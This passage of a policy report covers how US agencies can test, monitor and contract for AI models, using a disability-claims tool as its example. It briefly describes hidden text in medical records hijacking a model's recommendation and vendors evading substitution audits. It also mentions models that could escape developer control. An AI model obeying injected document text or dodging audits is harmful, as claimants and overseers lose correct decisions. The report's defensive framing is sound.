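If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and *D* is close to zero. Suppose instead that two old answers, or two new ones, match at 60% of positions on average, while an old and a new answer match at only 55%. Then *D* = 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates *D*. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports a change.

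Gao and colleagues first tested the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. It detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It detected every swap between models except within the Llama family, where it detected swaps between some pairs only about 75% of the time. This exception matters to agencies because a new version of the same product is a swap within a family.

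They then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, while Microsoft Azure's and Together AI's passed every one. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.) One Perplexity service differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. These services are no longer current, but about a third of them gave buyers something measurably different from the model they had chosen by name.

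Different wording doesn't necessarily mean different quality. In writing computer code, the one task the researchers could score automatically, *D* explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. If a vendor tells the disability tool to write shorter sentences, *D* will jump even though no recommendation has changed. The method is therefore most useful as an inexpensive first check that prompts the agency to rerun the files with known answers when *D* rises.

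### Detecting a substituted model

Much of the later research concerns sellers that advertise one model and serve another. According to *KBF* (2026), they do this because top models cost much more to run than budget ones and customers can't see which one answers them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services, which offer unofficial access to well-known models. Using Gao and colleagues' test among others, it found that one service's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. Federal contractors have more to lose than these sellers, but an integrator that charges a fixed price and pays the developer per query would still save money by using a cheaper model for part of the work.

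Partial substitution is hard to detect from accuracy figures. If the advertised model is wrong on 5% of files and a cheaper one is wrong on 10%, sending one file in ten to the cheaper model raises the overall error rate only to 5.5%. A test on 1,000 files would be very unlikely to detect that increase, even though the claimants whose files go to the cheaper model face twice the risk of an error.

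*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that can detect substitution at this level. The test estimates how probable each answer would be from the genuine model, adjusts for legitimate differences in how providers run it, and counts the improbable answers that remain. It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. It also met its false-alarm target on all 26 services running the genuine model. But the tester scores the answers on its own hardware, which seems to require a copy of the genuine model, so the method would suit open models better than closed ones.

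The method in *KBF* identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, using only queries to the developer's official service and the suspect one. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable for a seller, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of producing none. An agency needs stronger evidence before accusing a vendor of fraud.

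A seller that expects an audit can also try to evade it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which providers escaped detection by substituting models at random or evading benchmarks. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

When an agency buys a finished product, the integrator's instructions and search function also change the answers. The disability tool's answers would therefore differ from those of the developer's official service even if the model inside were genuine. Unless the contract gives the agency a direct connection to the model, the agency can only compare the tool's answers with its earlier ones. That comparison can show that the tool has changed since the first test, but not that it contained the promised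 model at the time.

### Seven days' notice

The agency can also require the vendor to report changes. GSA's contract clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, has required this since it took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor has seven calendar days to report any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less truthful or worse at its work. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, according to Zava. The contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any negative effects it found.

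In practice, the contractor is the first to judge what is material, and the published accounts of the clause mention no numerical threshold. Suppose an update makes the disability tool wrongly deny 8% of valid claims instead of 7%. The contractor may consider one point immaterial, especially if the new model scores higher on general benchmarks. At an agency that decides 400,000 valid claims a year, it would mean 4,000 more wrong denials. The contractor might not know about the increase, since it has no reason to test the model on disability files unless the contract requires it. The seven-day period won't start until the contractor identifies the decline.

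Many contractors also depend on a model's developer to tell them about changes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use a model they don't control. In July 2026, BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to revise the notice requirements and objected to duties that service providers can't carry out. The objection is fair when a developer changes a model without telling the integrator. But the integrator then can't notify the agency, so the agency can't rely on notice alone.

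An agency could define a material change in the contract. For example, the contract could require the vendor to report every change to the model, prompt, filters or routing, and the agency would treat a change as material if it altered more than 3% of recommendations on the fixed test files. The vendor would have to send many more notices, but wouldn't have to guess which changes matter to claimants.

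The seven days are the contractor's deadline for reporting and don't give the agency time to prepare. At a million claims a year, the agency would decide about 19,000 claims in that week. If the change had raised the rate of wrong denials by two percentage points, about 150 people would have had valid claims denied before the notice arrived. The number would be higher if the contractor was slow to identify the problem.

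Once it has the notice, the agency can rerun its fixed files within a day. If the results are worse, it can have examiners decide the affected kinds of claim without the recommendation, or suspend the tool, as the clause allows. It should also reopen doubtful claims decided after the change. To find them, it needs the date of the change and a log of which version produced each recommendation, so the contract should require both.

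### Pinning, advance notice and retesting

GSA's June 2026 draft would have helped agencies test changes before they reached claimants. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026), it required 30 days' advance notice of material changes, such as a switch of provider. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that adding or replacing a language model counted as a material change.

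Zava describes a softer final clause, under which the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side before it discontinues or replaces a model, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The law firm PilieroMazza traces the "reasonable efforts" wording to the June draft, which softened an earlier version. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it's available.

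Thirty days is enough for some tests. If the agency already has 1,000 files with settled answers, it can run both models on them in a day or two and spend the rest of the month studying the files where the models disagree. If it has to start from nothing and two examiners each spend an hour on every file, the work takes 2,000 hours, or about 12 examiners working full-time for the month. The agency should also keep the files and the scoring software on its own systems. Zava points out that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic's old model retired, so a customer relying on both would have lost its model and its testing tool together.

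Version pinning goes further than notice, because the vendor agrees to keep serving one dated version until the agency approves another. This protects the agency from unannounced upgrades and keeps its test results valid for longer, but not indefinitely. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic retired in November had the date 29 September 2025 in its name, so it lasted about 14 months. Pinning the model also doesn't prevent changes to the rest of the service. The Llama services that failed Gao and colleagues' test all offered a named model with published weights, yet they gave different answers. A useful pinning term would therefore also cover the system prompt, filters, routing and numerical precision. The vendor will probably charge for this, since it has to keep a separate configuration running for one customer.

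The most serious drawback is delay in fixing security flaws. Suppose the developer discovers that hidden text in a medical report can make the model recommend approval, and releases a version that resists the trick. An agency that requires a 30-day retest would decide roughly 82,000 claims with the vulnerable version, while more people may know how to exploit it. If it adopts the new version without testing, it might get a model that wrongly denies more valid claims.

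An agency can reduce this conflict by treating security fixes differently from ordinary upgrades. The vendor could install an urgent fix at once and report it the same day. The agency would rerun its fixed set of files that night and do the full test later. Ordinary upgrades would wait for the full test. Because this gives the vendor a reason to label upgrades as security fixes, the agency should ask what flaw each fix repairs and require the vendor to keep the old version available. In the example, removing hidden text before the model reads a file would also give the agency more time for the full test.

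## Expertise inside agencies and help from outside

To rerun a fixed set of files overnight, an agency needs experts who can choose the files well, others who can tell a real change from chance, and others who can write a contract that permits the test. The federal government has lost many of these experts since January 2025.

### The skills an agency needs

| Skill | What it adds to a test of the disability tool | Who usually has it |
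|---|---|---|
| The program and its law | The correct answer for each file, and how much harm each kind of error does | Claims examiners and program lawyers |
| Measurement and statistics | The sample, its size, and a way to separate real differences from chance | Program evaluators and economists, often in another office |
| Testing of language models | Changes of wording, attacks hidden in records, checks on settings and versions | A few engineers and data scientists, if any |
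| Contracting | Access to the system, notice of changes, and a remedy if the tool fails | Contracting officers, many of them new to AI |

A benefits agency usually has the most expertise in its own program. An examiner who has decided thousands of claims can spot a tool confusing two back conditions, an error an outside engineer would probably miss. Statistical skill is less common, but introductory textbooks cover the formulas for comparing error rates. People who can test language models are the hardest to find, because private companies also hire them and often pay far more.

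Each missing skill undermines the test differently. An engineer who doesn't know the program may treat past decisions as the correct answers. An examiner with no training in statistics may declare the tool fair after testing only 200 files from each group. A contracting officer working alone may buy a tool that keeps no log of which version produced each recommendation.

OMB tells agencies that, when they buy AI, they should form teams from several fields, including technology, law, civil rights and program evaluation. In M-25-21, OMB also requires the larger agencies to plan how they will recruit, train and keep staff who can work with AI, though these plans came at a bad time for recruiting.

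### Departures and new recruits

The Biden administration ran a "National AI Talent Surge" in its last 18 months to bring specialists into government. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* cites a recruiter who helped hire about 250 of them and estimated in April 2025 that about 10% were still there. Many had been on probation or fixed terms, which made them easy to dismiss. Elon Musk, who led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, eliminated 18F, an office at GSA whose technologists helped other agencies build digital services. It was one of the few places where a small agency could get help from people it couldn't afford to hire.

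OMB's M-25-21, issued that same April, told agencies to recruit people with experience in "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". These are skills for building AI, and someone who has scaled a chatbot may never have measured whether it treats two groups of people alike.

Losses across the wider federal technology workforce were much larger. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications employees left between 20 January and 31 December 2025. Agencies hired only about 2,300 replacements, for a net loss of 17,228. About 450 of those who left were laid off, and the rest mostly retired, resigned or took an offer of paid leave, though many former employees say they left under threat of a layoff. Most of these people probably ran networks and databases, so the figure doesn't show how many AI testers the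 government lost.

Agencies have also lost people with the other skills. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has lost about 2,600 disability claims examiners since January 2025 and hired 19, according to *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026), an analysis of federal personnel data. The VA normally hires about 1,000 between January and August. About one in five federal lawyers left between the end of 2024 and March 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Legal talent leaving Trump administration in droves*. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) describes heavy cuts at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, two places an agency might look for help with sampling.

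For a tool like the one in the disability example, the loss of examiners may matter most. At least two examiners have to decide every test file again, which takes time away from the backlog. The shortage also makes a tool meant to save time more attractive and leaves fewer people to check its recommendations.

The administration's main answer is Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists for two-year terms. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 had started work by mid-November, against a goal of 1,000 for the first group. Those 500 equal about 3% of the net loss in 2025. Hiring has sped up since early summer, when 10 people were at work in May and about 60 in June, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says it will reach its goal. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that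 in August OPM also told agencies to make technology recruiting central to their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers. The Pentagon has its own branch of the program, described in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026).

Young engineers may well know language models better than their managers do. But an engineer who spends the first year building a set of test files will leave a year later, and whoever reruns those files will need good notes. And few new graduates have the standing to tell the head of a claims division that a tool isn't ready.

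### Buying AI without the experts

For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials at those four and the Commerce Department. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. GAO didn't choose the purchases at random, so they can't show how common each problem is. But it's telling that all five named the same shortage, including the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which GAO had picked partly because their AI buying was relatively mature.

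One of the purchases, VA's Automated Decision Support, is similar to the disability tool. It uses machine learning and language processing to help assess veterans' benefits claims. Officials told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they had limited technical expertise. Agencies with limited expertise tend to choose on price and presentation, and examiners then have to deal with any weakness in the tool.

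Agencies also can't solve the shortage by giving staff a standard test, so someone at the agency has to design the test. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet because AI services vary so much.

The most avoidable problem GAO found was that agencies didn't record what they had learned. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a vendor's model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions absent from its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues, and the agency kept using the vendor for another 12 months. VA gave up a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although VA was buying other AI for suicide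 prevention.

People at these agencies had done the difficult part by noticing a fault or judging the value of a tool. Writing down what they learned takes almost no effort, and it matters more when so many of the people who know are leaving. GAO recommended that the four agencies require staff to collect such lessons and send them to a shared library that GSA manages, and all four agreed.

Training can help especially with contracting. The AI Training Act of 2022 required OMB to set up AI training for staff who buy technology, and GSA holds monthly meetings on buying and using AI. More training is still needed. Staff on Maven, a military program that finds possible targets in images, still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses after a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting officers. A course can teach a contracting officer which questions to ask, but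 the agency still needs someone who can judge the vendor's answers. Maven's managers eventually put computer scientists, testers and security specialists on the same teams. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to a large contract, and a civilian agency could do the same.

### The Defense Department's responsible AI staff

In October 2026, GAO reported on Responsible AI, the Defense Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. OMB's practices apply only partly to the department because of its national security systems, and it doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. The department is still a useful case because it started early, adopting ethical principles for AI in 2020 and issuing a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022.

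The Defense Department's Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. In 2023 the department authorized ten positions for this work, including an AI ethicist. It had filled three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The division is part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

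Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, or 126 for each of the three staff members, and thought the real number was higher. The military services and defense agencies do most of the work on their own systems, so the three staff members don't have to review everything, but they are the people a service would ask for help.

A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and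 GAO warned that it could lapse again. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

- Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three didn't know.
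- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance, or begun to.

Nine oversight bodies are of limited use if only six of the ten offices have identified what could go wrong. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent 378, but the pattern resembles what auditors found at the IRS, where the rules existed before staff could show that they had followed them.

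The Air Force also told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. So even a department with the Pentagon's buying power doesn't always get this information.

GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but has completed neither. Progress may be slow because the department hasn't finished defining which of its employees belong to its AI workforce, as GAO had previously recommended. It planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. Until it finishes, it can't say how many AI specialists it has or how many more it needs.

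### What CAISI tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST at the Commerce Department, specializes in evaluating AI models for the government. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. A benefits agency is unlikely to get this kind of access from a developer on its own.

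CAISI has mostly published work on capabilities and security. In October 2026, it and the company Scale AI released their first joint benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with.

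Other federal testing has a similar focus. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that a NIST program launched in July will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety. In June, President Trump signed an order on vetting advanced models for national security risks. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, notes that companies take part voluntarily and that the order allows 30 days for vetting before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

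A benefits agency could not learn from any of this whether a model wrongly denies more claims from one group than from another. A model could refuse every dangerous chemistry question and still misread psychiatric records. Some security tests are relevant to agencies' own uses, though. If CAISI found that hidden text in a document could take control of a model, every agency that feeds outside documents to that model would want to know.

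Agencies probably would not hear about it if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a problem with a vendor's model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and NIST's director has been its acting head since. More than 700 people left NIST itself in 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics.

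Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings that embarrass the industry, which would matter to any agency that relied on those findings. Others think the connection could bring the center more prominence and money.

### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

GSA's USAi platform is closer to what agencies need. It gives federal employees access to models from several developers, and GSA presents it as a place to try them before buying. GSA also tests the performance of the leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their higher prices. The platform was free at first, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA will start charging for it.

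In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluation on USAi. According to GSA, CAISI will help it evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test models in real federal workflows. CAISI and GSA will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that these will cover assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance after deployment, tailored to each agency's mission.

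This is the most promising of the central efforts for high-impact uses, because a real federal workflow could include reading a claim file. But GSA and NIST promised agencies methods, not CAISI's results for particular models. USAi is also mainly for chat and administrative support, and GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses need additional testing.

An agency that tries a model on USAi sees how the model behaves without the vendor's instructions, search function and filters. This can help staff find the cause of an error. If the disability tool misses a diagnosis on page 212 of a file, staff could give that page to the same model on USAi, provided the platform offers the same version and the agency is allowed to put medical records on it. If the model finds the diagnosis there, the fault probably lies in the vendor's additions. If it misses the diagnosis again, the model's developer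 needs to fix the problem.

### Outside auditors and state laws

Developers also face more checks from outside the government. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

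An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, such as finishing safety tests before it releases a model. A good audit would make a system card more believable, because someone other than the developer would have confirmed that the tests took place. It wouldn't cover an integrator that built the disability tool on top of the model, and it wouldn't measure errors on disability claims. The agency would also need to see the findings, which it could request before buying.

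Several states have turned similar promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

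These laws deal mainly with disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also limits the term to a few causes, such as help with making weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. An update that led the disability tool to deny 4,000 more valid claims a year would almost certainly not count, so the developer would not have to report it.

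Published frameworks can still help an agency assess claims about a model's general behavior, since they show how a developer tests for deception or loss of control. Incident reports would be better evidence, but developers send them to state officials, so a federal agency that wants them should ask the vendor for copies. The Illinois audits could become the most useful of these checks because an outsider will repeat them every year, but they will arrive after many agencies have chosen their tools.

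### Who should test what

The main argument for central testing is that specialists are scarce. If ten agencies use the same model and each needs two specialists to attack it, they need 20 in total. One team of five could do the work once, probably better, and share the results. A central body also has more bargaining power than a small agency, whose threat to buy elsewhere won't worry a company with a billion users. Developers have given government institutes deeper access than most outside testers get, and a developer would rather answer one set of questions than ten.

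The argument for agencies doing their own testing is that results depend on context. OMB's practices apply to each use, and only the agency has the files, the examiners and the authority to say what a correct decision is. NIST's face recognition tests showed that results can differ greatly between police photographs and border photographs, and disability files differ from veterans' files in many more ways than those photographs differ from each other. A pass on a central test could even do harm if managers took it as permission to skip their own tests.

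The government has in effect proposed to divide the work. The administration's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to develop the science of measuring AI models and to publish guidelines that help agencies "conduct their own evaluations". For the disability tool, a sensible division might look like this:

| Question | Central team | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Can hidden text in a document control the model? | Attacks the model in depth and shares what works | Tries those attacks on the finished tool |
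| Has the developer changed the model? | Checks each popular model every day for everyone | Reruns its own files when the answer is yes |
| Did training penalize what the model wrote in its reasoning? | Asks the developer once, under a confidentiality agreement | Uses the answer to decide how far to trust the records |
| How often does the tool wrongly deny valid claims, and to whom? | Lends a statistician to plan the sample | Decides the correct answers and runs the test |
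| Do examiners catch the tool's mistakes? | Supplies a standard design for the experiment | Runs it with its own staff |

This division only works if information moves in both directions, and at present very little does. CAISI has stopped publishing its results, and the agencies GAO studied weren't collecting the lessons they learned. Also, if a central team made a mistake, lost its director or came under political pressure, every agency that relied on it would have the same gap at once.

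Lending people may be easier than sharing results. A statistician from a central team could spend two weeks at a benefits agency, plan the sample with its examiners, and leave them a test they can rerun. The claim files would stay at the agency, and the developer would have no secrets to protect. 18F worked much this way on digital services before the government closed it.

An agency that has only one specialist and can't borrow others should probably assign that person to test for wrong denials. CAISI, another agency or an outside researcher may eventually find a security flaw in a popular model, but nobody else will measure errors on this agency's claims.

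## Contract terms as a means of oversight

A specialist who measures a tool's wrong denials needs permission to run thousands of test files through it, a way to see which version produced each result, and a copy of the results. OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not vendors, so the agency has to secure these terms in the contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, while vendors are still competing for the sale.

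### Buying on the seller's terms

Agencies buy most AI as a commercial product, much as they buy office software. In 1994 Congress told them to prefer commercial products that meet their needs, so that they would stop paying for custom versions of things already on the market. The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases, but the revisions emphasize the same preference, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

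The preference affects the terms of sale as well as the product. Under the FAR's long-standing rules for commercial software, an agency accepts the license the vendor customarily offers the public if it complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The agency generally can't demand technical information that other customers don't get, unless the vendor agrees.

Under these rules, which make sense for a word processor, the agency starts with roughly what a private insurer would get with the disability tool: accounts for its staff, a user guide, and a promise that the service will usually be running. The vendor may keep the right to change the model at any time. Some software licenses also forbid customers to publish performance tests without the seller's permission, which could stop one agency from sharing its error rates with another.

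GSA already overrides some of vendors' standard terms through a clause in *48 CFR Part 552* on unenforceable terms in commercial supplier agreements. For example, a vendor can't hold an agency to a promise to cover the vendor's legal losses. But overriding these terms doesn't give the agency a right to test the vendor's AI model.

The government can also ask for better terms. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) argues that GSA may depart from commercial practice to protect the government's data, but that doing so costs more. The vendor may need separate systems, new controls and new commitments from its own suppliers, and will charge for them. An agency with a limited budget should therefore first pay for the rights its tests require.

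### What OMB tells agencies to put in the contract

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, lists subjects that an AI contract should cover. Several bear on how well an agency can check a model:

- **Testing and monitoring:** the agency can evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly throughout the contract.
- **Data use:** the vendor can't train publicly or commercially available models on the agency's nonpublic data, or on the outputs, without explicit consent.
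- **Portability:** the agency can move its data, and models or code made for it, to another vendor.
- **New AI features:** the vendor gives notice before it adds AI features to a product under contract.
- **High-impact uses:** the terms allow the agency to carry out M-25-21's minimum practices.

The right to test is the most valuable contract term, but a vendor can't price it if the contract says only that the agency may test "regularly". The contracting officer has to settle how many queries the agency may send, at what fee, and whether they go through the ordinary service or a separate test account. Comparing wrong denials between two groups took about 11,000 files. If the vendor charged $2 per file, the fees would come to $22,000, which is little compared with the 22,000 hours of examiners' time. A limit of 500 test queries a month would do far more harm than the fee, because the same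 comparison would take almost two years.

The term on data use also protects the agency's test files. These are agency data, so a vendor that trained a commercial model on them would breach the contract.

Data portability helps oversight less directly. If only the vendor holds three years of recommendations and examiners' corrections, it knows that the agency can't easily replace the tool. An auditor would also need those records to trace which claims a faulty version of the tool affected.

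Requiring vendors to give notice of new features helps agencies avoid high-impact uses that nobody has assessed. If a case-management program gains a button that summarizes medical files, examiners may come to rely on the summaries before anyone tests them. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to consider also requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a language model.

### Two levels of disclosure

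M-26-04 sets two levels of information that an agency can request about a language model. Every solicitation must request the first level, which consists of the usage policy, cards, user guides and feedback channel. Where practicable, agencies should also add M-26-04's requirements to existing contracts before extending those contracts.

The second level is optional and depends on the planned use. Besides bias tests and standing instructions, OMB suggests asking which outputs the safety filters block, whether the developer attacks its own model to look for bias, and whether anyone changed the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. An agency can also ask about product features, such as a tool that compares the outputs of different models or a setting that makes the model cite its sources. These features would probably help the disability agency more than another document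 would, because its staff could use them to check the tool's work.

However, OMB wants these requests to focus on actions "directly relevant to the Principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A test of how often the tool misreads medical evidence fits under truth-seeking, but a comparison of wrong denials between racial groups is harder to justify, particularly under an order titled "Preventing Woke AI". The agency can avoid a dispute by requesting the comparison under M-25-21, which requires the agency to assess effects on civil rights.

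OMB also advises agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". OMB says this wording is meant to help an agency terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It can also matter if the government later accuses the vendor of fraud.

### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. The government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

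*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) is the main case on what makes a falsehood material. A teenager on Medicaid died after treatment at a mental health clinic in Massachusetts, and her parents later learned that most of the staff who had treated her lacked proper licenses. The clinic had billed Medicaid for their services without mentioning this. It had never expressly certified that it followed the licensing rules, but the Supreme Court held that a supplier could still be liable, because a bill that describes specific services and leaves out a breach of an important requirement can be a misleading half-truth.

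The breach must be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard demanding, and minor breaches don't meet it. If the contract describes a requirement as a condition of payment, that is relevant but not conclusive evidence that the requirement is material. If the government knows about a breach and still pays in full, the Court treats that as very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

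Suppose the integrator's monthly invoices list queries to a named frontier model, but the integrator secretly sends one query in ten to a cheaper model. The government would have a strong case, because the invoices contain a specific statement that the integrator knows is false. If the substitution cost the agency $600,000 over a year, the integrator could owe three times that amount, or $1.8 million, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each of the 12 invoices, at 2025 rates.

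A vendor that claimed its tool was 95% accurate after a poor test faces less legal risk if it honestly believed the figure. A vendor could also meet every term that OMB wants agencies to mark as material, by supplying all the documents on OMB's list, even if its tool misread one psychiatric record in five. An agency concerned about wrong denials should therefore also mark its own terms on accuracy, model version and notice as material.

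The agency's later conduct may matter more than the label. If its tests reveal the substitution but a manager with a backlog of claims keeps paying the invoices without complaint, the integrator can argue that the agency never cared which model it got. The agency should object in writing as soon as it finds a breach. If it can't do without the tool, it should also record why it is still paying.

The Act may help most by giving insiders a reason to come forward. An agency is unlikely to notice a 10% substitution from accuracy figures, but the engineer who set it up could report it and earn a share of the recovery.

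### GSA's clause in three versions

M-25-22 and M-26-04 leave each agency to write its own terms. GSA has tried to write a single set of terms for the contracts other agencies buy through, which Alston & Bird lists as the Federal Supply Schedule, the Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts and OASIS+. An agency that buys the disability tool through its own contract doesn't get GSA's terms automatically.

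GSA issued the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. It published a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The final text appeared in GSA memo RGO-2026-01, as updated on 28 September. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing rules before a formal rulemaking. According to Will, contracting officers could use the clause at once, had to use it from 19 October, and may add it to existing contracts.

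| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | A language model will process government data | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature |
| Testing | The government may test the live system at any time, with tests it need not disclose | The government shares enough for the contractor to fix alleged faults | The government may run automated assessments |
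| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | The contractor "must ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | The same | "At any time" |
| Vendor's own terms | The clause overrides them | The same | The same, including click-through terms |
| Other companies | The contractor answers for every service provider | Duties pass to companies by role, such as developer or integrator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
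| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A percentage that the contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |

The testing right is the most useful term for a high-impact use. In March, GSA reserved the right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which includes the integrator's instructions, search function and filters as well as the developer's model. The contractor also had to supply tools to run the tests automatically. In the final clause, as Will reports, GSA reserves the right to test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" of the government's choosing. "Other factors" is broad enough to include wrong denials of disability claims.

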